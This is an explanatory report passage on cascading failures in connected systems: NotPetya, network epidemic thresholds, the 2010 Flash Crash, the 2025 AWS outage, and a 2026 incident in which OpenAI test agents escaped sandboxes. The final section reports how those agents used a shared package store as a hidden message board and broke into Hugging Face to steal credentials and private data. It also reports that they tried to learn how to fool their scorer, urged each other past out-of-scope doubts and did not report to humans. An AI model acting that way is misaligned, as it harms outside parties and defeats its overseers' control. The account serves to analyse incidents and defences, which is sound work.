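The shipping company was Maersk, which used M.E.Doc in its Ukrainian offices. It had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers and put its losses at $300 million. NotPetya affected loading and unloading at 76 ports, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. A teaching case from Columbia SIPA (2022) uses Maersk to show the value of segmenting a network and having a robust data recovery plan. Such a plan needs at least one copy of the data that the worm cannot reach, a condition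 that PocketOS's backups failed to meet.

Estimates of NotPetya's total cost depend on which victims they include. An early total for companies that had reported losses, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, was $1.2 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) puts the losses of three victims alone at nearly $1 billion. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* reports worldwide estimates of up to $10 billion. That figure is plausible because many firms never published their losses, but it is an upper estimate.

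The attack shut down production at the drug company Merck, which had to borrow HPV vaccine from the US national stockpile, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The damage also cascaded through late deliveries to firms whose own computers were not infected. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without borders*, traced the disruption from the firms NotPetya hit to their customers, and found that the spread to customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

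ESET thought NotPetya's creators had underestimated how far the program would spread, and the New York Fed's economists, in Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), also call the spread inadvertent. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* blames the Russian military, names Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors as the main targets, and attributes the wider damage to the program's "indiscriminate design". Russia has denied responsibility.

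The choice of Ukrainian software and the restriction to local networks both suggest that the attackers had Ukraine in mind. However, foreign firms with offices there used the same software, and such firms were known to link their offices' networks. The attackers may have overlooked this or not cared, and the code is consistent with either explanation.

### When a contagion dies out

A standard model from the study of epidemics shows how the layout of a network affects a worm's chances. Each infected machine infects each clean neighbour at a rate β, and its owner cleans it at a rate δ, after which it can catch the infection again. The layout is a table A, called the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two machines have a link and a 0 everywhere else. While few machines have the infection, the list x of each machine's chance of having it changes over time as

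dx/dt = βAx − δx.

The first term is infection arriving from neighbours, and the second is cleaning. Multiplying by A usually changes the pattern of infection across the machines, but certain patterns keep their shape and only grow or shrink. The largest factor by which A can scale such a pattern is its largest eigenvalue, λ₁. That pattern grows at the rate βλ₁ − δ, so the infection dies out if

β/δ < 1/λ₁.

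*An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) uses this value as the dividing line. An infection dies out exponentially below it, while above it the infection persists and can break out across the network. The result depends little on the details of the disease. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) finds that in a wide range of published models, a network's layout affects the threshold only through λ₁.

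If every machine in a network has four links and starts with an infection level of 1, each machine receives 1 from each of its four neighbours, or 4 in total. Every machine's level is multiplied by 4, so λ₁ is 4 and the threshold is 1/4 = 0.25.

Now arrange 100 machines in a ring, link each to its two neighbours, and link all of them to one hub. The average number of links per machine is almost the same as before, at 3.96. Give the ring machines a level of 1 and the hub a level of h. A ring machine receives 2 from its neighbours and h from the hub, while the hub receives 100, so the pattern keeps its shape if

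2 + h = λ and 100 = λh.

Substituting h = λ − 2 into the other equation gives λ² − 2λ − 100 = 0, so λ₁ = 1 + √101 ≈ 11.05. The threshold is about 0.09, just over a third of the earlier threshold.

Suppose a worm crosses each link about once every five days and owners clean an infected machine after one day on average, so β/δ is 0.2. The worm dies out in the four-link network but persists in the network with the hub. To get below the hub network's threshold, owners would have to clean machines in about 11 hours on average, compared with 30 hours in the four-link network. With 10,000 machines around the hub, the threshold falls to about 0.01, while the threshold for a four-link network stays at 0.25 however large the network is.

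Protecting the hub therefore helps far more than protecting any other machine. If the hub can't catch or pass on the infection, the worm can spread only around the ring, and the threshold rises to 0.5. If the machines need a shared service, using ten hubs that each serve ten machines gives a threshold of 0.23, which is high enough to stop this worm.

*Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (Van Mieghem, 2014) shows that the formula's value, 1/λ₁, is a lower bound on the true threshold. An infection below this bound cannot become a lasting mass infection, but one slightly above it may still die out. The bound is less accurate for star-shaped networks, which the hub example resembles.

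M.E.Doc's update server was dangerous for a different reason. It sent software to its customers but did not install software from them. If the links from the hub run only outward, the hub adds nothing to λ₁, and the threshold stays at 0.5. The worm in the example would eventually die out, but an infected hub could already have sent it to all 100 machines in a single update, and a program that destroys data on arrival would have done its damage by then. Sending each update to a few machines first, and waiting before sending it to the rest, would help much more than faster cleaning.

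### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The lessons about connections apply fairly directly to AI agents. An agent confined to "the local network" may be able to reach anything connected to that network by VPN, and a package store can distribute an agent's mistake as widely as M.E.Doc's server distributed NotPetya. The threshold formula applies only when something, such as an error or a habit of cheating, copies itself from agent to agent. Stuxnet also gives some reason to limit both which systems an agent can reach and what it can do on them, since the limit on actions may hold after the limit on reach has failed.

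The comparison with AI agents is weaker on how each finds routes. Stuxnet could spread only in the ways its developers had written into it. Langner believes they added most of these in a later version, after losing the trusted person who had carried the earlier one into the plant. People had to solve that problem and release new code, which analysts could then read to list every route it used. By contrast, when a credential did not work, the PocketOS agent found another in an unrelated file, a route that nobody had written for it.

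Blocking a list of known routes is therefore less reliable against an agent than against a worm. A limit inside the agent is also less dependable than one inside a worm. Every copy of Stuxnet compared the computer's clock with a stored date in the same way, whereas an agent has to interpret an instruction to stop on a certain day and may misjudge it. A credential that expires on the server enforces the date without relying on the agent's judgement.

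But an agent's flexibility can also keep it in scope. NotPetya could not recognise that it had left Ukraine, whereas an agent can read a company's name on a login page, see that the company has nothing to do with its task, and stop, even if its operators have connected it to the wrong network. It may also write down its doubts, which a monitor can act on. None of this helps if the agent notices the evidence and then explains it away.

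## The 2010 Flash Crash and the 2025 Amazon outage, two cascades between automated systems

Stuxnet and NotPetya were self-copying programs that people released on purpose. Automated systems can also bring each other down without self-copying code or an attack. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs helped push US share prices down by about 5% in minutes and back up almost as fast. In October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, interfered with each other and started an outage that lasted more than 14 hours.

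Neither case involved an AI agent. But Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, expect similar failures among AI agents, because agents that share an environment can together cause harm even when each behaves as intended.

### How the Flash Crash unfolded

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account in September 2010. It is part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length and adds an analysis of individual trading accounts.

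At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, with prices already falling that day, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth $4.1 billion to protect against losses on shares it held. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

Tying sales to volume normally stops a large order from swamping the market, because the program slows down when few people are trading. Over the previous three days, volume had averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and finished in 2 hours and 20 minutes. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. The program sold 35,000 contracts in the first 13 and a half minutes, about 2,600 a minute, which was five times the ordinary pace.

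High-frequency traders, whose software trades very quickly and holds little, bought many of these contracts at first. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which together rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, about a ninth of what the program sold during the fall. So the traders soon had to sell too, often to each other. The official report found that in 14 seconds near the low, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

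Meanwhile, the price fall was itself reducing the number of buy orders, because many firms had set their trading systems to pause after unusually large price moves. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number that morning. Other investors were selling heavily by then. Kirilenko and colleagues put sales by all accounts reducing their positions at 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute around the low. At that rate, the remaining buy orders would have lasted three to six seconds.

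At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange that runs the E-mini market paused trading for five seconds. The price had fallen 5.1% since 2:32, mostly in the last three and a half minutes. According to the exchange's owner, CME Group, trading resumed at 1056.75 and the price reached 1097 within three minutes, a rise of 3.8%.

The selling had already spread to ordinary shares. Arbitrage traders, who profit from small price gaps between markets, had been buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares. Falling share prices then triggered stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops below a set level. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) recount in *The Flash Crash* that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices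 at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices had recovered by 3:08.

### The dispute over causes

The data company Nanex disputed the importance of the large sell order. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises its finding that the program waited for buyers instead of forcing trades through, and sold most of its contracts after the low. The official figures are consistent with that timing, as 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were sold after the pause. The program also targeted only 9% of trading, so it could not have caused the crash without strong reactions from others.

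Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. As prices fell, these traders managed their holdings much as they had on the three previous days, but they often bought or sold the last contracts available at a given price just before it moved, leaving slower traders with a worse price. This speeds up small price changes when the market is calm, but adds to the decline when prices are already falling.

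Other researchers point to a breakdown in the links between markets. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, the economist Bart Zhou Yueshen says he and Albert Menkveld found that prices for the same shares drifted apart across exchanges just before the crash. The shares that drifted first also crashed first. Without arbitrage, a seller in one market can reach only the buyers in that market. At the widest gap, E-minis cost over 1% less than a fund that tracks the same index. The researchers estimate that this cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, which would make it a victim of the crash as well as a possible cause. They call their evidence "suggestive" in their paper, *The Flash Crash*.

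Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, was breaking the law that day. He later admitted to spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his orders made up 20–29% of all waiting sell orders for E-minis before he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., and they contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers.

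Aldrich and colleagues doubt that Sarao's orders caused the crash. The orders were several price steps away from the current price, and orders that far away had almost no relationship with later price changes. They also argue that he could not have foreseen such an effect. Sarao admitted manipulating the market, but a settlement is weak evidence of how much the manipulation contributed to the crash.

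They favour the official account, and their simulation shows that a large sell order could produce such a crash when traders are nervous. But nobody can rerun the day with one trader removed, and outside researchers have never seen the trading programs' code. The explanations are also mostly compatible, because an order that is harmless in a market with plenty of buyers can be dangerous in one that has lost its links to other markets.

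### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that during the E-mini pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. New bids could therefore build up instead of being matched with sell orders as they arrived.

A single circuit breaker can stop all E-mini trading because every trade goes through one exchange's computer. Price is also a simple measure of trouble, and a five-second wait does little harm because the orders remain in place. Shares were harder to protect because they traded on about a dozen exchanges. More than three minutes after the pause in Chicago, Accenture's shares still fell to one cent.

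Computer networks seldom have a single point where all actions can be stopped. An AI agent may act through a command line, a browser and several outside services, with no common point between them. An operator can create one by sending all the agent's actions through a single gateway, but the gateway can't stop actions that take another route.

It is also unclear how much of the recovery the pause explains. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in the index-tracking fund began arriving late on the public price feed just as the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label the trades as delayed, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have left because the prices looked wrong and returned once the label showed that the reports were late. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and allow that the recovery may have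 needed the pause as well.

A circuit breaker can speed up a fall if traders rush to sell before it closes the market, which economists call the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive this effect from a model of a market-wide halt and report supporting data. China's experience in January 2016 is also consistent with it. A new rule there halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after 7%, and it closed the market early on two days in its first week. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise prices and added to volatility.

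By contrast, *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found that trading slowed as prices approached the trigger. The length of the halt may explain some of the difference, because a trader who expects to be locked out until the next day has more reason to sell early than one who expects a short interruption.

### How Amazon's address record became empty

The Amazon outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many customers and many of Amazon's own services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a server's name into numerical addresses. These addresses change often as Amazon adds and removes machines, so software keeps the DNS records up to date.

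According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region*, one part of this software, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Another part, the Enactor, writes the plan into the address records. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor so that updates would continue if one failed.

Late on 19 October 2025, two of the copies interfered with each other:

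1. A slow Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began updating the records, but met unusual delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a fast Enactor wrote one of them into all the records.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for Northern Virginia and replaced the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat its check.
4. The fast Enactor began its routine clean-up of very old plans. It deleted the slow Enactor's plan, which was now in use, and the record lost all its addresses.

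Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when processes happen to act in a certain order. It resembles Shajari's example of an approved order that is out of date by the time it takes effect, and it has a similar remedy, checking again at the moment of writing. AWS had added the spare copies for reliability, but they also made the race possible.

The deletion left the software in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from making further updates, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers traced it to DNS by 12:38 a.m. It had damaged some of the internal tools they needed for the repair. They got those tools working again at 1:15 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

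### Why the outage outlasted the repair

The main disruption continued for almost 12 hours after the database repair, until 2:20 p.m., because the repair did not fix other services that had failed. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, tracks its physical machines through leases that it must renew every few minutes, and renewal requires DynamoDB. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but EC2 could not start new ones on machines whose leases had expired.

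When DynamoDB recovered, EC2 tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. This led to what AWS calls congestive collapse, in which requests timed out before EC2 could finish them and each timeout produced another request.

A simplified example shows why waiting does not help. Suppose 5,000 machines request a lease at the same moment, the manager handles 100 requests a minute in order, and each request expires after 10 minutes. The first 1,000 succeed. The other 4,000 expire, and their machines send new ones, which join the queue behind the expired requests. The manager takes 40 minutes to work through the expired requests. By then the new requests have expired too, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. If engineers instead clear the queue and admit 500 requests at a time, all 5,000 machines have leases after 50 minutes.

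AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers began limiting new requests and restarting the lease managers at 4:14 a.m., which emptied the queues. All the machines had leases by 5:28 a.m.

New virtual servers could then start, but a backlog in another system delayed their network connections. Load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, regularly check that each server is healthy. These checks failed on new servers that had no connection yet, then passed, then failed again, so the load balancers repeatedly removed working machines and put them back. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of use. AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back.

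Some effects reached beyond Northern Virginia. Customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not log in with certain credentials in any region of the world for about an hour and a half, because a defect made the service look up user groups in Northern Virginia. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

AWS's customer-support site moved to another region as planned. Its designers had set it up to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate users.

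AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, test EC2's recovery process at scale, and slow incoming work when queues grow long.

### The arithmetic of overload

The limit on removing capacity makes sense because the remaining servers have to take on a removed server's traffic. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and each receives 85, for a total of 850. If one fails, the other nine receive about 94 each and keep working. If two fail, the other eight receive about 106 each, which is more than they can handle, so they fail too.

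In general, if n servers each carry a load L and have a capacity C, the group survives k failures only if

nL / (n − k) ≤ C.

To survive two failures, the ten servers must normally carry no more than 80 requests each. Alternatively, the remaining eight can refuse 50 of the 850 requests, about 6%, and serve the rest.

Now suppose a faulty health check marks three working servers as dead. Removing all three leaves seven with 121 requests each, and the whole group fails. A rule that allows only one removal leaves nine with 94 each, and the group keeps working. If the three really are dead, the same rule keeps sending traffic to two dead servers, so about 22% of requests fail, which is still better than losing everything. The rule does harm when the servers are lightly loaded. At 50 requests each, removing all three dead servers would have been safe, so the rule makes about 22% of requests fail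 for no benefit.

Physicists have studied a related effect in pairs of networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the computers that control it. In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) modeled two networks in which every node has a partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it stays connected to the main part of its own network. When some nodes fail, their partners fail too. This cuts off more nodes, and the partners of those nodes then fail as well.

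For two random networks with an average of k links per node, the fraction μ of nodes that still work at the end satisfies

μ = p(1 − e^(−kμ))²,

where p is the fraction of the first network that survived the initial damage. This has a solution above zero only if p is at least 2.4554/k. With four links per node, that is 61%. A single network of the same kind keeps a connected main body until only 25% of its nodes are left. The pair also fails much more abruptly. Just above the limit, about 31% of nodes still work, and just below it, none do. A single network shrinks gradually to nothing.

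The model leaves out overload, and the server example has only one network, but in both, a system looks healthy until a small additional loss destroys it. The dependencies among AWS's services were also more complicated than the pairs in the model. Xing and Lin recommend mapping such dependencies before a failure, including those between an AI system's hardware, software, models and agents. The Redshift defect suggests that even a service's owner may not know all of its dependencies.

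### Fast isolation and wrong isolation

Automatic defences can stop a cascade before people know that it has begun. The E-mini's steepest fall took three and a half minutes, too little time for people to meet and agree on a response. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives the example of an electricity network that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent failures elsewhere. Those failures could occur while the network waited for a person to approve the isolation.

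They also describe the opposite danger, that isolating a substation or rerouting its traffic may disrupt neighbouring systems, possibly in another country, whose government could mistake the disruption for an attack. Automatic protection made the Amazon outage worse when load balancers removed working machines while capacity was already short. Engineers switched off this automatic failover almost three hours after detecting the problem.

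Even an accurate detector can cause many wrong isolations, because attacks are rare. Suppose it examines 100,000 events a year, including ten real attacks. It catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, causing about 100 wrong isolations. If stopping an attack saves $1 million and a wrong isolation costs $20,000, the detector saves $10 million at a cost of $2 million. But if one wrong isolation in 20 starts a cascade that costs $5 million, the five cascades cost $25 million, and the operator would be better off without automatic isolation.

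Yazdinejad and colleagues propose deciding in advance what a defence system may do on its own. It might be allowed to isolate part of a computer network for a limited time, but never to change the settings of the relays that protect power lines. If its confidence was low or its action might affect another operator, it would have to ask a person or switch to a mode with fewer powers. They note that most current systems already work under such tight rules, and that fully autonomous ones remain largely conceptual.

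Their proposal is sensible for actions whose effects are well understood, but they illustrate it with an invented scenario and have not tested it. The rule about other operators is the hardest to apply, because the system must identify who depends on the part it is about to isolate. The system may also need approval in cases where milliseconds matter. Time limits help when the system isolates something by mistake, because the connection returns unless a person renews the block. But if the alarm was right and nobody responds in time, the attacker also regains the connection.

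## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The most serious of the 2026 incidents, unlike the Flash Crash and the Amazon outage, involved software that chose its own steps as it worked. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. During the tests, agents escaped their sandboxes and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

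OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the fullest account, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion from the victim's side. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gives an outside view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents wrote to themselves and to each other.

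### The boundary OpenAI intended

The test, ExploitGym, is a capture-the-flag exercise with 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text, called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that stop customers from using the models for dangerous hacking.

Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the other agents. Because the agents needed to install software, OpenAI let them use one shared service, an internal package store that fetched software from the internet for them. Until early July, many evaluation runs (each a single agent's attempt at a single task) logged in to the store with the same credential.

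This layout closely matches the earlier payroll example, so the boundary held only as long as the store fetched nothing except packages.

The store also kept some of what agents sent it in places where other agents could read it. This created an indirect path between every pair of agents. With 1,000 agents, a diagram of the approved connections would show only 1,000 links to the store, although there would be 999,000 one-way routes between agents (1,000 × 999).

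### How the agents began leaving each other messages

The messages began during training, two months before the break-in. On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach, so it left a note in the package store asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board. The shared credential already let the agents write to the store, so they did not have to exploit a flaw.

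By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the store, partly by using information on the board. The same day, agents in an unrelated training task used Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed online to create a repository there. OpenAI found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion, but it means agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts six weeks earlier.

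One OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know about the board or how much it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to agents that were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

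The agents kept going for another week, until their heavy use of the store made it fail late on 4 July. Responders then discovered that agents had taken over the store. The responders took it offline, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights, and brought a rebuilt store online on 6 July. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

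The new boundary lasted less than two days. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store, and that afternoon they started a new message board there. OpenAI had closed the flaws it knew about, but the store was still connected to both the agents and the internet, so agents needed only one more unknown flaw to get through. Removing the shared credential did not stop the messages, because agents could still write to the store without it.

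This time the board grew quickly. METR counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages within three hours of the first post on the main board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. They also developed rules for telling each other to wait or stop, but these worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

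### What the agents did at Hugging Face

The agents turned to Hugging Face because they guessed it might host material related to their tests. On 9 July, they took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without a login. This gave them a machine outside OpenAI to work from. The next day, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board so that agents on other tasks could use them.

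Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent used a flaw in Hugging Face's data-processing system to read secrets from one of its servers. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands in one data-processing program. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several groups of connected servers. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July, the agents:

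- ran commands in 41 of the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, and took full control of at least one underlying machine;
- collected credentials for its cloud accounts, databases, private network, code storage and internal messaging;
- downloaded four private code repositories;
- copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file belonging to CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym.

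They also changed one private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but it never became part of a product.

Customers were affected much less than this list suggests. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, summarized in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the two tests, and no other customer content. Like Stuxnet, the agents reached far more than they damaged, but unlike Stuxnet, they had no fixed check to hold them back. They did little damage mainly because they were looking for something specific. Their credentials would probably have let them do much more.

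Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including the preparations on the outside machine. The agents averaged nearly three actions a minute. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but failures hardly set the agents back because they could immediately try something else.

The attack may also have ended early by chance. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process shut them down. Activity had already fallen when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

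In July updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, using credentials that were already exposed online. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security system uses a language model to separate serious signals from routine alerts, and a combination of these signals revealed the attack. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

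Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The investigators switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. When the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used.

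OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. It discovered its role in the breach because agents were also breaking into its own research network in a separate attack. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an OpenAI system, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

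On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that its own evidence included the name of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July, 13 days after its agents regained internet access.

Schneier asks why US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the incident with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the internet in 1988. But Robert Morris released the worm on purpose, and prosecutors would find it harder to show that OpenAI intended its agents to enter anyone else's systems.

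### Why the agents went so far

The clearest cause is that many agents had tasks they could not complete. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The remaining 7% came from the other 700 tasks. An unsolved task was therefore

(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

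METR reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate 30–40% of its practice programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved, but both figures may be right, because a model could sometimes get the correct flag by another route. An agent given a broken task had no approved way to report the problem and give up, so it kept looking for alternatives.

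OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be persistent. This internal research model, which the company never planned to release, powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Some agents could work for several days, and agents were more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. This may be partly because agents that work longer have more chances to come across the board.

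Much of the agents' effort was based on a mistake about how OpenAI would score them. Within hours of starting the new board, they found a way to work out the flags without breaking into the practice systems. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, which includes a check that the agent used the intended flaw, and they concluded that their answers would fail. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed, and the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

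OpenAI's first statement and Hugging Face's timeline describe the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. It had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Of these 100, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The two motives overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both a solution and how OpenAI had scored it. METR did not check the classifications in detail.

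### Habits the models learned in training

The research model had received rewards for similar behaviour before. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not see. It accessed the original, copied it, and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which its interface did not allow. It took control of the computer to change the time, and also received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the model's training runs.

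The habit of contacting other agents probably also came from training. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool, and believes they carried this behaviour over to settings where the tool was switched off. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised contact stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply.

The research agents that started the July board had trained while the earlier board was open. Rebuilding the package store deleted the old messages but could not undo anything the model had learned from using them.

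These findings are strong evidence that training contributed, but they do not show how much. They come from OpenAI's own later search of its records, and the model changed in other ways while probing increased, so the increase does not isolate the effect of any one reward. Removing the rewarded shortcuts and retraining the model would be a better test.

### How agents influenced one another

Once an agent had shown that the attack on Hugging Face worked, the share of agents on the board taking part rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. Many wrote that the attack was out of scope. One decided to continue anyway because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's systems. It resumed when a fellow agent, which had no more authority to approve the attack than it did, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

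Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt at the test but might teach the others about the scorer. When one agent was reluctant to give up its remaining time, another urged it to go ahead because the result would "save hundreds".

A few agents refused to take part in the attack. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials played a leading part, but it vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from the hijacked machine because it considered this manipulating a real person. But METR found only three to six agents that considered reporting the activity to a human, and none did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they saw no way to do it.

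Findings also outlasted the agents that made them. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found code and key material that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator rights. Ending an agent's run does not remove what it has left in a shared service.

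In a separate attack on the store, an agent replaced the store's copy of a trusted test component with its own version. Any system that installed the component would have run the agent's code, which is the same danger the payroll server faced in the earlier example. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran that code.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, shut down the research model, and removed the package store from the research environment where the tests had run. Its longer-term repairs aim to prevent any single flaw from letting a model escape. High-risk code must now run inside a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer. Two independent layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and the other around the wider group of machines, restrict the code's connections to approved destinations. OpenAI also forbids even indirect internet access for this work,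 apart from a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web content to tasks that need them.

This repair is better than the one in early July, which mostly blocked particular flaws in a service that stayed connected to both sides. Cutting a connection also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. How much the second network layer adds depends on whether it is independent of the first.

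OpenAI now also requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. Staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour and must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and they then have 30 minutes to assess it. On that schedule, this rule would have led them to pause the tests on 19 July by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule might have made an even bigger difference on 27 June, when responders established that the alert was genuine and still let the test continue, but only if they had classed the alert as serious enough for the rule to apply.

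OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the situation that led most of the agents to the message board, and it could help even where a sandbox has a flaw. In late August, the company was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind while it tested the changes on smaller ones.

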